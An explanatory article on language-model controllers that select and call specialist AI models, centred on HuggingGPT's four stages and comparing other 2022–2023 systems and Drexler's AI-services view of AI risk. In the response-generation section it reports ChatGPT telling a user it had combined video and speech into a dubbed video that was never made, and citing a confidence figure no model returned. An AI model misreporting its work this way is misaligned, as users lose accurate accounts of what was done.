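# Language-model controllers that select and call specialist AI models

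## What are language-model controllers, specialist models and AI services?

A language-model controller is a language model that answers a request by splitting it into subtasks, choosing another AI model for each, calling those models, and writing a reply from their outputs. Many papers call it an orchestrator. Several research groups built such systems in 2023. The best known is *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), which uses OpenAI's ChatGPT to select and call models from the public site Hugging Face.

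In early 2023, no single publicly available model could fulfil a request to describe a photograph, count the objects in it, and read the answer aloud. The request requires one model to turn the image into a sentence, another to find the objects, and a third to turn text into speech. It also requires something to put them in order, since the speech model has nothing to read until the other two have finished.

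HuggingGPT handled each part of this, but in separate demonstrations. In one, a user asked how many objects were in a picture, and the controller called an object detector and a captioning model. The detector returned eight labelled boxes with coordinates and confidence scores: two buses, two airplanes, two people and two trucks. The captioning model returned "a large jetliner sitting on top of an airport tarmac". Neither output answered the question, since the detector's list had no total and the caption mentioned only one plane. The controller received both outputs as text and replied that the picture contained eight objects.

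In another demonstration, the user wanted an image of an invoice number read aloud. The controller sent the image to a text-recognition model, then passed the recovered characters to a speech model, which produced an audio file. Shen and colleagues picked these examples themselves, so the examples illustrate the arrangement but are little evidence of how often it works.

### The parts of such a system

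A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to assign probabilities to words. It writes by producing likely words one after another. *From Image to Language* (2023), a survey of systems that answer questions about images, uses "large" for language models with a few hundred million to billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). ChatGPT is a large language model that OpenAI trained further to hold a conversation and follow instructions.

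A prompt is the text given to a language model as input. It can include instructions, worked examples and the conversation so far, and it does not change the network. HuggingGPT uses a prompted controller, which is ordinary ChatGPT with a prompt that explains the job and shows sample requests. Each sample comes with a task plan that lists the subtasks, their inputs and how they depend on one another. Other groups have built trained controllers by adjusting a language model's weights so that it delegates well, usually through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward).

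A specialist model does one kind of task. The detector in the airport example takes an image and returns boxes, and it can't answer follow-up questions. "Specialist" describes the model's job, not its size or quality, so Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text, counts as one. HuggingGPT could plan for 24 kinds of task, including summarising text, detecting objects in a photograph, recognising speech and generating video.

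A controller gets specialist models from a model hub, a public store of trained models such as Hugging Face. Each model usually comes with a model description, the text and metadata a controller uses to assess what the model can do. The model's developers typically write this description, which may cover function, architecture, supported languages and licence. A controller like HuggingGPT's relies almost entirely on these descriptions, but their quality varies. The description of FLAN-T5, a text model from Google, opens more like an advertisement than a specification: "If you already know T5, FLAN-T5 is just better at everything".

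A language model only writes text, so it uses tool calls to run other programs. A tool call is a piece of text in an agreed format that names a program and its inputs. Ordinary software around the language model detects this text, runs the program, and puts the result into the next prompt. The program may be a calculator or a web search, but in the systems described here it is mostly another AI model.

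*Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft system from March 2023 in which ChatGPT directs work on images it cannot see. When a user uploads a picture, the surrounding software saves it under a unique filename instead of sending it to ChatGPT. The software then adds an invented exchange to the conversation, in which the user gives the filename and the assistant confirms that the image has arrived. From then on, the controller passes filenames instead of images. The prompt has to include instructions to rely on the visual models' outputs and not to make up image content or filenames.

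A language-model controller selects models for each request, so a fixed chain of models does not have one. In Latent Space's *OpenAI Realtime API*, a developer recalls building a voice mode for GPT-4 in March 2023. A speech-to-text system turned his voice into a prompt, GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model spoke it. He decided which model would handle each task when he built the system, and every request followed the same order. This is static matching. HuggingGPT uses dynamic matching, in which the language model identifies the tasks in a request and picks a model for each one while the system runs.

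### Why the idea appeared in early 2023

Chat models had become good at following instructions but could handle only text. Meanwhile, model hubs had accumulated many narrow models for images, speech and video, which lacked the chat models' ability to follow instructions.

Wu and colleagues used a prompt to connect ChatGPT to 22 existing visual models, which together ran on four graphics processors. For each model, the prompt gave a name, a note on when to use it, the format of its inputs and outputs, and sometimes an example. A developer could add a model by writing another entry, with no retraining. They also considered training a single conversational model on images as well as text, but objected that this would take a great deal of data and computation, and that a developer might then have to train another model for video and another for voice.

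Shen and colleagues gave a broader set of reasons. Language models could not process images or speech. Real requests often combine several subtasks, which requires scheduling several models. And on some hard tasks, general language models still did worse than expert models tuned for those tasks. The first reason no longer applies once a general model can process images and speech, but the last applies for as long as some specialist model is better at its task.

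The release of an application programming interface (API) for ChatGPT also made controllers more practical. An API is a channel through which programs exchange data and instructions (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI makes its ChatGPT and Whisper models available via cloud APIs*, 2023). OpenAI released this one on 1 March 2023, letting outside programs use ChatGPT, which people had mostly used by typing into a window. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper* also reported a 90% cut in the cost of running ChatGPT since December, which matters for a controller because a single user request sets off several calls to the language model. The API cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Visual ChatGPT ran on text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The more likely cause is that language models could by then follow instructions well enough to keep to a rigid output format, which the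 surrounding software needs in order to recognise a tool call.

Single models that combined text and images already existed in research. Shen and colleagues cite three, Flamingo, BLIP-2 and Kosmos-1, as the rival line of work. In the same month as Visual ChatGPT, OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement presented a model that accepted both images and text, though it wrote only text and image input was a research preview closed to the public. So single models were already starting to gain the abilities that controllers supplied when the first controllers appeared.

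It closed in stages. In September 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) introduced images and voice to ChatGPT. Voice still used a chain of separate models. AIwire (2023) reported that OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the user's words and a new text-to-speech model spoke the reply. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o replaced this chain with a single neural network that processes all its inputs and outputs, whether text, image or sound, and answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average. The developer with the home-made voice mode had waited about a second for GPT-4 to begin, and another second or two for the models that ran before and after it.

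Developers now call such systems omni models, and *OmniVChat* (2026) lists examples from OpenAI, Google, ByteDance and several others. One of the newer ones, GPT-Realtime-2, accepts text, audio and images and produces text and audio, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. A single model can therefore now handle the kinds of input and output in the request about the photograph, so anyone who still builds a controller needs a reason other than ChatGPT's inability to process images.

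### Drexler's AI services

The people who built controllers wanted ChatGPT to handle images and sound. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had earlier wanted to forecast what very advanced AI would look like. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) set out to replace a view that had shaped much of the earlier discussion of AI risk. In that view, artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives as a single agent that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable, and each rewrite makes it better at the next. I. J. Good had sketched this feedback loop in 1966, and Nick Bostrom examined its dangers at length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

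Drexler's objection starts from the fact that AI systems come from research and development. That work consists of many loosely connected technical tasks, such as designing chips, building benchmarks and searching for better network architectures, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. If AI can automate human tasks bit by bit, it can also automate the AI research tasks that people still do. AI research would then speed up gradually, and the technology would improve faster and faster without any one system having to improve itself.

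In Drexler's account, this process produces AI services. The glossary of the forum LessWrong defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler is a little looser and calls these bounds typical of services. Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, is his name for a growing set of services that can come to cover any task, because one of them is the service of developing new services. The set as a whole then has general intelligence, but no single service needs to have it. In his 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in CAIS takes the place of "general" in AGI. Developers still make agents, such as self-driving cars, but as products for particular jobs. Drexler means CAIS partly as a description of how the field already works and partly as advice on how to keep it safe.

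Drexler's standard example is a translation system, which takes in text, outputs a translation and then stops. More knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology would improve its translations, and it could conceivably have more knowledge than any human. Drexler sees no reason why that would lead it to make plans. In the talk, he described it as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another, which users apply repeatedly, and denied that it is an agent. Much of his argument depends on this example because it separates how much knowledge a system has from how much it pursues goals.

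Translation is also one of HuggingGPT's 24 tasks, and companies still sell it as a separate service. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduces a live translation model for developers, with more than 70 input languages and 13 output languages, at $0.034 a minute. This model is a bounded service in Drexler's sense. OpenAI sells it alongside a transcription model and GPT-Realtime-2, a general voice model that reasons about requests and calls tools, much like a controller.

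Drexler also wrote that combinations of specialised services can supply complex ones, and that some services might coordinate others. Software engineers have long combined services in this way. The developer who gave GPT-4 a voice was doing this kind of service composition when he joined several services to do together what none of them did alone. In HuggingGPT, a language model combines the parts afresh for each request, and the system's builders may never have looked at those parts.

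Whether this is the composition of services that Drexler described, with a model in the engineer's place, depends on whether the controller is another bounded service or a general system that uses such services. The specialist models fit his account easily. An object detector, for example, has a narrowly bounded task. The controller is harder to place because it is a general model that interprets what people want, makes a plan and directs other systems, and Drexler argued that general capability did not need any such system at the centre. Calling the controller an agent does not settle the matter. In the talk, Drexler was inclined to use that word for anything best thought of as directed toward goals, planning and interacting with the world, and he was content for many services to be agents so long as their tasks stayed bounded.

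## How does HuggingGPT turn a request into model calls?

HuggingGPT is a Python program built around a language model, ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues divide the work into four stages: task planning, model selection, task execution and response generation. The program uses ChatGPT in every stage except task execution.

Microsoft's *JARVIS* (2023), the code published with the paper, follows the same four stages. It also contains checks and shortcuts that the paper leaves out, and several of them handle decisions that the paper seems to leave to ChatGPT.

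### Task planning

The planning prompt contains instructions about the output format, a list of permitted task types, some worked demonstrations, the conversation so far and the user's new request. ChatGPT has to answer in JSON, a notation for structured data that a program can read without interpreting any prose. For the photograph of the airport, the first entry in its answer was:

`{"task": "object-detection", "id": 0, "dep": [-1], "args": {"image": "example1.jpg"}}`

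Each entry has four slots. The "task" slot holds the task type, and "id" numbers the subtask so that other entries can refer to it. The "dep" slot lists the subtasks that must finish before this one can start, or -1 if there are none. The "args" slot holds the inputs, which can be text, an image or an audio file, either from the request or from an earlier subtask.

ChatGPT must pick the task type from a list. The paper lists 24 types, with nine for text, nine for images, four for audio and two for video. The released code has 35, mostly because it uses twelve separate types for ControlNet, a method for making an image generator follow an outline, a depth map or a pose. Shen and colleagues stress that a developer can add a model by supplying only its description, without changing the prompt. This works for a model whose task type is already listed, such as another object detector. For any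 other model, a developer must first add the task type to the prompt, and usually also write code to prepare the model's inputs and process its outputs.

The demonstrations show ChatGPT how one subtask can depend on another, which is hard to explain with instructions alone. They may also lead it to plan more subtasks than it needs. One demonstration uses four subtasks (captioning, image classification, object detection and visual question answering) to answer a question about what an animal is and what it is doing. This conflicts with an instruction in the released code's prompt to use as few subtasks as possible.

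Shen and colleagues also set ChatGPT's temperature to 0, so that it picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) instead of sampling among several. They slightly raised the scores of the tokens that the format requires.

The conversation log lets a user refer back to earlier files. When the log gets too long, the released code drops the oldest messages, two at a time, until about 800 tokens remain free for the answer. One conversation in the paper suggests that these references don't always work. A user asked for an outline drawing of a photograph of giraffes and zebras, then for a zoo picture based on that drawing, but the printed plan for the second request used the original photograph. When the user next asked for the objects in "the above image", the plan used the newly generated picture.

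The program tries to read ChatGPT's answer as JSON. ChatGPT has instructions to return an empty list when it cannot break a request into the listed tasks, and in that case the program passes the user's message to ChatGPT as ordinary chat. It does the same if the JSON is malformed, or if the whole plan is a single text task such as a summary.

The released code then discards what ChatGPT wrote in the "dep" slots and works out the dependencies again from the inputs. If subtask 2 takes the output of subtask 1, it has to wait for subtask 1, while a subtask that uses no earlier output can start at once. ChatGPT still determines the order, but only through which outputs it assigns to which inputs.

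### Model selection

At this point the program has identified the type of model it needs, such as an object detector, but hasn't selected a specific one. A prompt has room for only a limited number of model descriptions, so the program shortens the list before sending it to ChatGPT. It keeps the models with the right task type, ranks them by their number of downloads on Hugging Face, and passes on the top K, where the developer sets K. Shen and colleagues treat downloads as a rough sign of quality, which is a weak assumption.

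The released code sets K to five and adds the condition that a model must be running. It checks the first 20 models for the task type and stops once it has found five that are currently available. ChatGPT then receives each model's name, where it runs, its number of likes, its language and tags, and the first 100 characters (about one sentence) of its description, which may be several pages long.

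The selection prompt also includes the user's request and the relevant entry from the plan. ChatGPT has to return the id of one model and a reason for choosing it, again in JSON. In the released code, the prompt includes an instruction to prefer models that run on the user's own machine, for speed and stability.

The program acts on the id without checking the reason, but it keeps the reason for the final stage, so the user may see it. In one demonstration, ChatGPT justified its choice of a speech model partly by saying it was "the most recent model in the list". In another, the user wanted an English sentence read aloud, and ChatGPT chose tts_transformer-es-css10, where "es" stands for Spanish.

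ChatGPT often doesn't choose the model. If only one suitable model is running, the released code uses it automatically. For ControlNet task types, the code picks the matching model by a fixed rule. It sends summarisation, translation, conversation and two kinds of text generation directly to ChatGPT instead of using a Hugging Face model.

That last shortcut matters for the comparison with Drexler because his standard example of a bounded service was a translation system. The paper lists T5 as a candidate specialist for translation, but the released code sends translation subtasks to the same general model that wrote the plan. So in 2023 the controller was already doing some of the specialists' work, specifically tasks that didn't involve images or audio.

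### Task execution

ChatGPT writes the whole plan before any specialist model has run, so when one subtask needs the output of an earlier one, ChatGPT writes a placeholder made up of a reserved tag and the earlier subtask's id. When the earlier subtask finishes, the program replaces the placeholder with the actual text or file path.

Microsoft's instructions for JARVIS include a small plan of this kind. The user wants an image that combines the pose in one photograph with the content of another. Subtask 0 extracts the pose from the first photograph, and subtask 1 captions the second. Subtask 2 generates an image from both results, so its "args" slot holds one placeholder for the pose and another for the caption. Subtasks 0 and 1 don't depend on each other's results, so the program starts them at the same time and runs subtask 2 after both finish.

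The program chooses a model for a subtask only when that subtask is ready to start. The second and third stages therefore overlap, although the paper presents them one after the other.

Each model runs at an inference endpoint, an address that receives inputs from the program and returns outputs. Shen and colleagues explain in an appendix why HuggingGPT uses two kinds. Hugging Face's own endpoints cover many models, but some models have no endpoint there, some take a long time to run, and network access may be restricted. Local endpoints on the user's machine are faster but cover fewer models. The program uses a model's local endpoint if there is one and Hugging Face's otherwise.

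When a subtask fails, the released code records an error as its result and then starts the subtasks that were waiting for it. If there is no output to replace the placeholder, the code uses the failed subtask's input instead. In the example above, if the image generator failed and the plan also included captioning the new image, the captioning model would caption the extracted pose, which is a stick figure. The program stops launching new subtasks once it has spent about 40 seconds waiting for earlier ones.

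ChatGPT sees these results only when it writes the reply at the end. It can mention that something went wrong, but the design doesn't let it make a second plan.

### Response generation

The last prompt contains the user's request, the plan, the chosen models and their outputs. Many of the outputs are structured data, such as boxes with probabilities or a ranked list of possible answers. The instructions are to answer the user directly first, then describe the process in the first person, give the full path of any file, and say so if the results contain nothing useful. The released code adds a warning that some of the results may be wrong. The program then sends ChatGPT's response to the user without checking it against the results.

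Sometimes ChatGPT has to reconcile outputs that disagree. In one demonstration by Shen and colleagues, a user asked what animal was in a picture and what it was doing. The classifier returned a tiger, with a score of 0.89. The question-answering model ranked "sitting" first, at 0.83, and "laying down" second, at 0.74. The captioning model described a striped zebra lying on a rock. ChatGPT replied that the animal was a tiger and that it was lying down. It seems to have rejected the caption's animal but kept its description of the posture, which is a reasonable way to combine three unreliable outputs. But it also reported 77.8% confidence in the posture, a number that none of the models had returned.

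The error in the astronaut example is plainer. The user asked for a video of an astronaut walking in space, with dubbing. ChatGPT planned two independent subtasks, one for the video and one for the speech, and the models produced two separate files. ChatGPT then replied that it had combined them into a dubbed video, but the plan has no subtask for combining files, and the results include no combined file.

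The researchers hand-picked both examples, but the examples show that an error can get through in the reply, which is free text. The plan, by contrast, has to fit a format the program can read, and the model id has to match a real model.

### The pose example from start to finish

The paper's overview example also involves a pose, and it is longer than Microsoft's. A user supplies a photograph of a boy and asks for an image of a girl reading a book in the same pose, followed by a spoken description of the new image. This takes six subtasks. Written with the task names of the released code, the plan looks like this:

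| Id | Task type | Waits for | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | openpose-control (finds the pose) | nothing | photograph of the boy |
| 1 | openpose-text-to-image (draws a new image) | 0 | the words "a girl is reading a book"; output of 0 |
| 2 | image-classification | 1 | output of 1 |
| 3 | object-detection | 1 | output of 1 |
| 4 | image-to-text (writes a caption) | 1 | output of 1 |
| 5 | text-to-speech | 4 | output of 4 |

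Subtask 0 has to run first because the image generator needs the pose. Subtask 1 then generates the picture of the girl. Three subtasks can then start at once, one to classify the picture, one to detect the objects in it and one to caption it. Only the caption is passed on, to the speech model, so the six subtasks run in four rounds.

As the paper describes the process, this request takes eight calls to the language model. One call produces the plan, six choose a model for each subtask, and one writes the reply. A plan with *n* subtasks therefore needs *n* + 2 calls. The released code makes only six calls here because it picks the two pose models by rule, and it would make fewer if only one model were running for some task. Running subtasks in parallel saves some time, but four of the six calls still have to happen one after another: the plan, the choice of a captioning model, the choice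 of a speech model and the reply.

The plan also limits what the user will hear. The speech model receives only the caption, so the audio could omit a lamp and a cat that the detector found beside the girl. ChatGPT can combine all three findings in its written reply, but only after the audio has been generated. To get a better spoken description, ChatGPT would have had to include another text step before the speech step in its initial plan.

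### The limitations that the authors state

Shen and colleagues list four limitations: planning, efficiency, context length and instability.

Planning depends on the language model's ability, and nothing guarantees that a plan will work or be the best available. HuggingGPT asks for the complete plan in a single call, which the paper calls global planning. Shen and colleagues compare this with AutoGPT, AgentGPT and BabyAGI, three experimental programs from the same months that ask a language model for one step at a time. That takes many more calls, and one wrong step can send the program into an endless loop. A global plan always ends, but any of its steps may be wrong. Shen and colleagues do not claim that their method is better, and they suggest that each approach could borrow from the other.

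They also expect planning to get harder as the range of tasks grows. This is a problem for HuggingGPT because its main attraction is that developers can keep extending it. Adding task types lets the system handle more requests, but it also gives ChatGPT more wrong options to choose from.

HuggingGPT is inefficient because each request requires several calls to a large language model. A user who wants one caption waits for three of these calls, to plan the task, choose a captioning model and write the reply, as well as for the captioning itself.

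HuggingGPT shows ChatGPT only the top K models because ChatGPT's context length limits how much text it can process at once. The best model for a request may not be among them. Shen and colleagues would like shorter and better summaries of what each model does, but the released code cuts each description off at 100 characters.

The HuggingGPT paper uses "instability" to mean that a language model may fail to follow its instructions or give a wrong answer, which can break the program that relies on it. The released code handles the simplest cases. For instance, if ChatGPT wraps its choice of model in extra text, the program searches the text for something that looks like an id. It has no comparable safeguard against a plan that is correctly formatted but wrong.

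### What the released code could run

According to the paper, more than 400 models were connected to ChatGPT, but the number a user could use depended on their hardware. For the default setup, Microsoft recommended a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and more than 284 GB of disk space. The ControlNet models took up 126 GB of the disk space, Stable Diffusion 66 GB and a single text-to-video model 42 GB. Loading every registered model required 80 GB of RAM according to one line of the instructions and 42 GB according to another.

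A lighter setup needed no local models, but it restricted the user to models that ran reliably on Hugging Face's servers. For a laptop, Microsoft suggested running only ControlNet locally and the other models remotely, though it warned that the remote endpoints were unstable. Developers could also request the plan alone, or the results without the final reply.

In the sample session in the instructions, the user asked HuggingGPT to count the zebras in three pictures, and it answered four. The captioning model had reported two zebras in the second picture and the detector had marked three, and ChatGPT used the detector's count. The reply also described an outline drawing of a fourth picture, which the user had not mentioned. The user then asked for the named entities in a passage about Iron Man. The right specialist model returned five names. A second model, which the request did not need,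 failed because it had received no text to search, and ChatGPT concluded, "Therefore, I cannot make it."

The public demonstration on Hugging Face has closed, according to Beebom's *How to Use Microsoft JARVIS (HuggingGPT) Right Now*, though anyone can still download the code. The project has 24,321 stars (bookmarks from users) but only 89 changes to the code, made by 23 people, according to Ecosyste.ms' *jarvis*, an entry in an index of open-source software. In July 2023 Microsoft announced that it was rebuilding the project and would release a new version soon. Its later announcements were for TaskBench, a benchmark, and EasyTool, a method of shortening tool descriptions.

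A lighter version also appeared that July in LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models. Its planning prompt has almost the same wording, but it gives ChatGPT a list of particular tools with their descriptions instead of a list of task types. ChatGPT has to name one of these tools in each entry of the plan, so planning and model selection become a single step. This removes the separate selection call for each subtask, but it works only while the list of tools is short enough to fit in the planning prompt.

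## How did other systems of 2022 and 2023 combine specialist models?

HuggingGPT plans every step before any specialist model runs. Other systems of 2022 and 2023 used similar components but set the order of the calls at different points. In one early system, engineers fixed the order when they built the system. In later designs, a language model either wrote out every step at the start or chose each step after receiving the previous result.

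### An exchange that engineers wrote in advance

*Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022) connects pretrained models by having them exchange text. Its captioning system combines GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, with an image-text model that can score how well a phrase matches an image but cannot generate text. The image-text model therefore scores phrases from supplied lists: types of place, types of object, four kinds of image, and six descriptions of the number of people. A program inserts the best matches into a captioning prompt, from which GPT-3 generates 20 candidates. The system keeps the candidate that the image-text model scores highest.

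The lists limit the information GPT-3 receives about the image. The phrases for people run from none to three and then to "several" and "many", so GPT-3 doesn't get an exact count when there are five people. Zeng and colleagues also note that the system usually misses details such as the colour of a shirt.

They tested the system on 100 images from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, because each run cost about $150 in GPT-3 fees. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which compares a caption with those that people wrote for the same image. The system scored 44.5, against 18.0 for ZeroCap, the best earlier method that had no training on the task. ClipCap, a model trained on COCO's captions, scored 152.4. Adding three sample captions to the prompt raised the system's score to 76.3, so part of its gap with ClipCap was probably due to differences in caption style.

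A second test, on pictures from articles, gives less support to combining models. The system scored 38.9, compared with 11.3 for a method trained for the task, but Zeng and colleagues found that the language model did about as well from the article's text alone.

The matching is static because the same models run in the same order for every image. GPT-3 writes captions but never chooses which model to call, so it is not a controller. An engineer would have to write a new exchange to handle a request about hats.

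### A router that picks a module

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from AI21 Labs in which a trained neural network, called a router, sends each request to an expert module. A module can be a language model or a program such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. One module's output can go to another, and requests that fit no module go to a general language model. Adding a module requires retraining the router, a step that HuggingGPT's design avoids.

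The router also has to extract the module's inputs from the request. For a calculator, "I had five balls and lost one" has to become 5 − 1. Karpas and colleagues tested this step with a language model of seven billion parameters, which they trained on labelled examples. (Later controllers learned to delegate through reinforcement learning.)

After training on one-digit numbers only, the system answered every addition problem correctly with numbers of up to nine digits. Its accuracy on multiplication never fell below 98%. GPT-3, without a calculator, got 80% of three-digit additions right and 9% of five-digit ones. The comparison somewhat favors the router, because the calculator does the arithmetic and the router only has to copy the right numbers and operation.

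Copying was also less reliable when the wording changed. A system trained on numerals got only 15.6% of problems right when the numbers appeared as words. A system trained on words also handled numerals, with 98.7% accuracy. So engineers could make the router dependable, but only for the kinds of phrasing they had thought to include. The experiments also began after a module had been chosen, and Karpas and colleagues left the question of how to choose well for a separate discussion.

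### One call at a time

Visual ChatGPT, the Microsoft system that passes filenames to ChatGPT in place of images, chooses tools one at a time. The program adds the line "Thought: Do I need to use a tool?" to the end of every user message. ChatGPT continues the text with either a tool call or a final answer. After each tool call, it receives the result and chooses again.

In one example, a user uploads a photograph of a yellow flower and asks for a cartoon-style red flower based on the photograph's depth. ChatGPT first calls a model that estimates depth, then one that draws a red flower from the depth map, then one that changes the style. Each new image's filename records the operation that produced it and the image it came from, which helps ChatGPT tell the depth map from the photograph.

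Wu and colleagues report no benchmark score. They removed parts of the prompt one at a time and showed the effect in single conversations. Without the visual models' names, ChatGPT guessed names until it found a real one or the run ended in an error. Without clear notes on when to use each model, it treated a request to change the style as a request to replace an object. These examples show how the system can fail but don't measure how often it does.

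The system can recover from an error by adding the error message to the next prompt, so that ChatGPT can try something else. However, nothing checks for wrong results that don't cause an error. Wu and colleagues wanted to add a module that would compare results with the user's intention, but they expected it to make the system much slower.

*MM-REACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of loop mainly to interpret images, while Visual ChatGPT mostly generated and edited them. ChatGPT requested a specialist model by writing a sentence that began with "Assistant," and contained a question and a file path. The program detected that word and called the matching model. Many of the models were commercial Microsoft services for tasks such as captioning images, reading text and recognising celebrities. In one demonstration, the system read several receipts and added up the cost of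 a trip.

ChatGPT receives an object detector's output as a list of names, each with four coordinates, and a sentence explaining the numbers. Yang and colleagues found that ChatGPT could sometimes use the coordinates to work out, for example, which object was on the left. They also conceded that text may be a poor way to convey some visual information.

Like Wu's group, they gave no accuracy figures, because, they said, nobody had built annotated benchmarks for such open-ended requests. They offered selected worked examples instead, including several that they judged competitive with PaLM-E, a Google model trained on images and text together. In another example, replacing ChatGPT with a text-only version of GPT-4 corrected the answer to a physics question.

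### A program that the language model writes

In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) had GPT-3 write a short program for each instruction. Their system, VisProg, shows GPT-3 a few example instructions with matching handwritten programs, followed by the new instruction. Each line of a program calls one of 20 modules and stores the output under a name that later lines can use. In a program that replaces a red car with a blue one, the first line divides the image into objects, the second selects the red car and the third draws a blue car in its place. GPT-3 writes the whole program without any information about the image.

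A program can also turn a hard question into easier ones. For example, to determine whether a small truck is to the left or right of some people in helmets, VisProg locates the people and crops the image to one side of them. It then uses ViLT, a model that answers questions about images, to check whether the crop contains a small truck.

On a sample of GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about photographs, ViLT alone got 47.8% right and VisProg got 50.5%. VisProg's answers were chosen by a vote across five runs, each with different example programs in the prompt. A single run with randomly chosen examples scored 48.2%, while a carefully selected set reached 50.0%, so the benefit depended heavily on the examples. On true-or-false statements about pairs of images, where guessing would get about half right, VisProg scored 62.4% and a version of ViLT trained on such pairs scored 76.3%.

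VisProg keeps a visual record of the inputs and outputs of each line of a program, so a person can find the line that went wrong. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 cases for each task. Wrong programs were the largest source of error on GQA, affecting 16% of cases. On the image-pair task, they estimated that a better question-answering model could raise performance by up to 24%.

They also used these records to reword failed instructions, for example by changing "CEO of IBM" to "most recent CEO of IBM". On a task of finding and naming people and objects, this raised the F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken labels, from 63.7 to 75.7. Accuracy on image editing rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. The system recovered from these errors only because a person read the record and tried again.

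*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) replaced VisProg's special notation with ordinary Python. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, receives some sample programs and a list of functions with their inputs and outputs, but not the code inside the functions. It can combine the functions with anything Python offers, including loops, conditions, sorting and arithmetic. When asked how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, it writes a program that detects the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children.

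Surís and colleagues evaluated the system on four benchmarks, without training it on any of them. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | ViperGPT | Best other system without task training | Best system with task training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO (find the object that a phrase describes) | 72.0 | 58.6 | 94.0 |
| GQA (multi-step questions) | 48.1 | 44.7 | 72.1 |
| OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge) | 51.9 | 50.6 | 58.8 |
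| NExT-QA (questions about videos) | 60.0 | none listed | 63.1 |

ViperGPT's RefCOCO result is the best evidence in these papers that arranging models well can improve performance. GLIP, the detector that ViperGPT uses, scored 55.0 on its own, 17 points below ViperGPT. The program also calls other models, so the code can't account for the whole gain, but Surís and colleagues found that disabling the Python functions reduced performance about as much as disabling the visual models. ViperGPT's GQA score is not comparable with VisProg's because VisProg used a smaller sample and a different question-answering model.

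Researchers still use this design. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) builds on VisProg and uses a newer language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write the programs.

### A planned list of modules

In *Chameleon* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the language model writes only a list of module names. For example, for a question about the persuasive technique in an advertisement, it lists a text detector, a knowledge retriever, a solution generator and an answer generator. The modules run in that order, and each one reads the question and a shared store of earlier results, then adds its own result to the store.

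Like HuggingGPT, this system plans first, but its plan has no slots for inputs or dependencies. Instead, engineers wrote rules for what each module reads from the store and writes back to it. They also narrowed the list of modules for each benchmark and supplied a default. On science questions, if a plan doesn't end with the solution and answer generators, the system runs only those two modules, so it still produces an answer but without its other tools.

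Seven of Chameleon's 13 modules are OpenAI language models with different prompts. The knowledge retriever, for instance, prompts a language model for background facts. Only two modules process images. Much of Chameleon is therefore one general model doing several jobs in turn, rather than a set of separate specialists.

Lu and colleagues compared Chameleon with GPT-4 prompted to write out its reasoning before answering. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, Chameleon with GPT-4 scored 86.5% and GPT-4 alone scored 84.0%. The improvement was largest on questions with images, where tools could supply missing information and Chameleon scored 77.6% against 71.5%. On questions with no accompanying text or image, Chameleon scored slightly lower, 92.1% against 92.9%. The best system trained for ScienceQA scored 91.7% overall.

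Chameleon scored 98.8% on TabMWP, a set of mathematics problems about tables, while GPT-4 alone scored 90.8%. Most of this gain did not require an elaborate plan, because GPT-4 scored 96.9% when it only wrote and ran a program for each problem.

The choice of language model also affected how Chameleon used its tools. On ScienceQA, ChatGPT included a web search in 3% of its plans and GPT-4 did so in 11%. GPT-4 consistently paired the search with the module that writes search queries, as the module descriptions advised, but ChatGPT did not. Chameleon's results therefore depend partly on GPT-4's ability to follow instructions.

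### A platform for millions of interfaces

All these systems chose from a short list of models. MM-REACT, for example, had to fit its models' descriptions, its examples and the conversation into 4,096 tokens. Wu and colleagues predicted that thousands or millions of models would have to be filtered before any were presented to ChatGPT.

*TaskMatrix.AI* (2023) proposes an ecosystem in which a general model, described as "a brain-like central system", has access to millions of APIs. The model outlines a solution, and the system matches parts of the outline to existing models and programs, including some that act in the physical world. Separate services would provide most of the abilities, as in Drexler's account, but they would depend on the kind of central general planner that he considered unnecessary.

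### One request through three designs

In a hypothetical example that none of the papers tested, a user uploads a photograph of five people, three of them in hats, and asks the system to count the people wearing hats and say the number aloud. Each controller can call a speech model, an object detector, and a model that answers questions about images. The detector wrongly returns an empty list.

A plan-first controller such as HuggingGPT might write three subtasks: detect the people and hats, turn the boxes into a sentence that gives the count, and read the sentence aloud. If the detector wrongly returns an empty list, the second subtask produces a sentence stating that nobody is wearing a hat, and the speech model reads it. The controller can warn the user in its final reply, but the recording is already wrong. The plan could also send the same question to the question-answering model as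 a backup, but the speech subtask would still have to name its source before anyone knew which model had failed.

A step-by-step controller calls the detector and receives the empty list before it does anything else. It can then query the question-answering model for the number of people wearing hats, pass the answer to the speech model and write its reply. No one has to plan for this failure in advance, but the controller does have to recognize that the empty list may be an error. It could instead interpret the list as showing that there are no people in the photograph.

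A program has to contain its recovery from the start. In the style of ViperGPT, with an added function for speech, it might look like this:

```
people = photo.find("person")
if len(people) == 0:
    count = photo.simple_query("How many people wear hats?")
else:
    count = 0
    for person in people:
        if person.verify_property("person", "wearing a hat"):
            count = count + 1
speak(f"Number of people wearing hats: {count}")
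```

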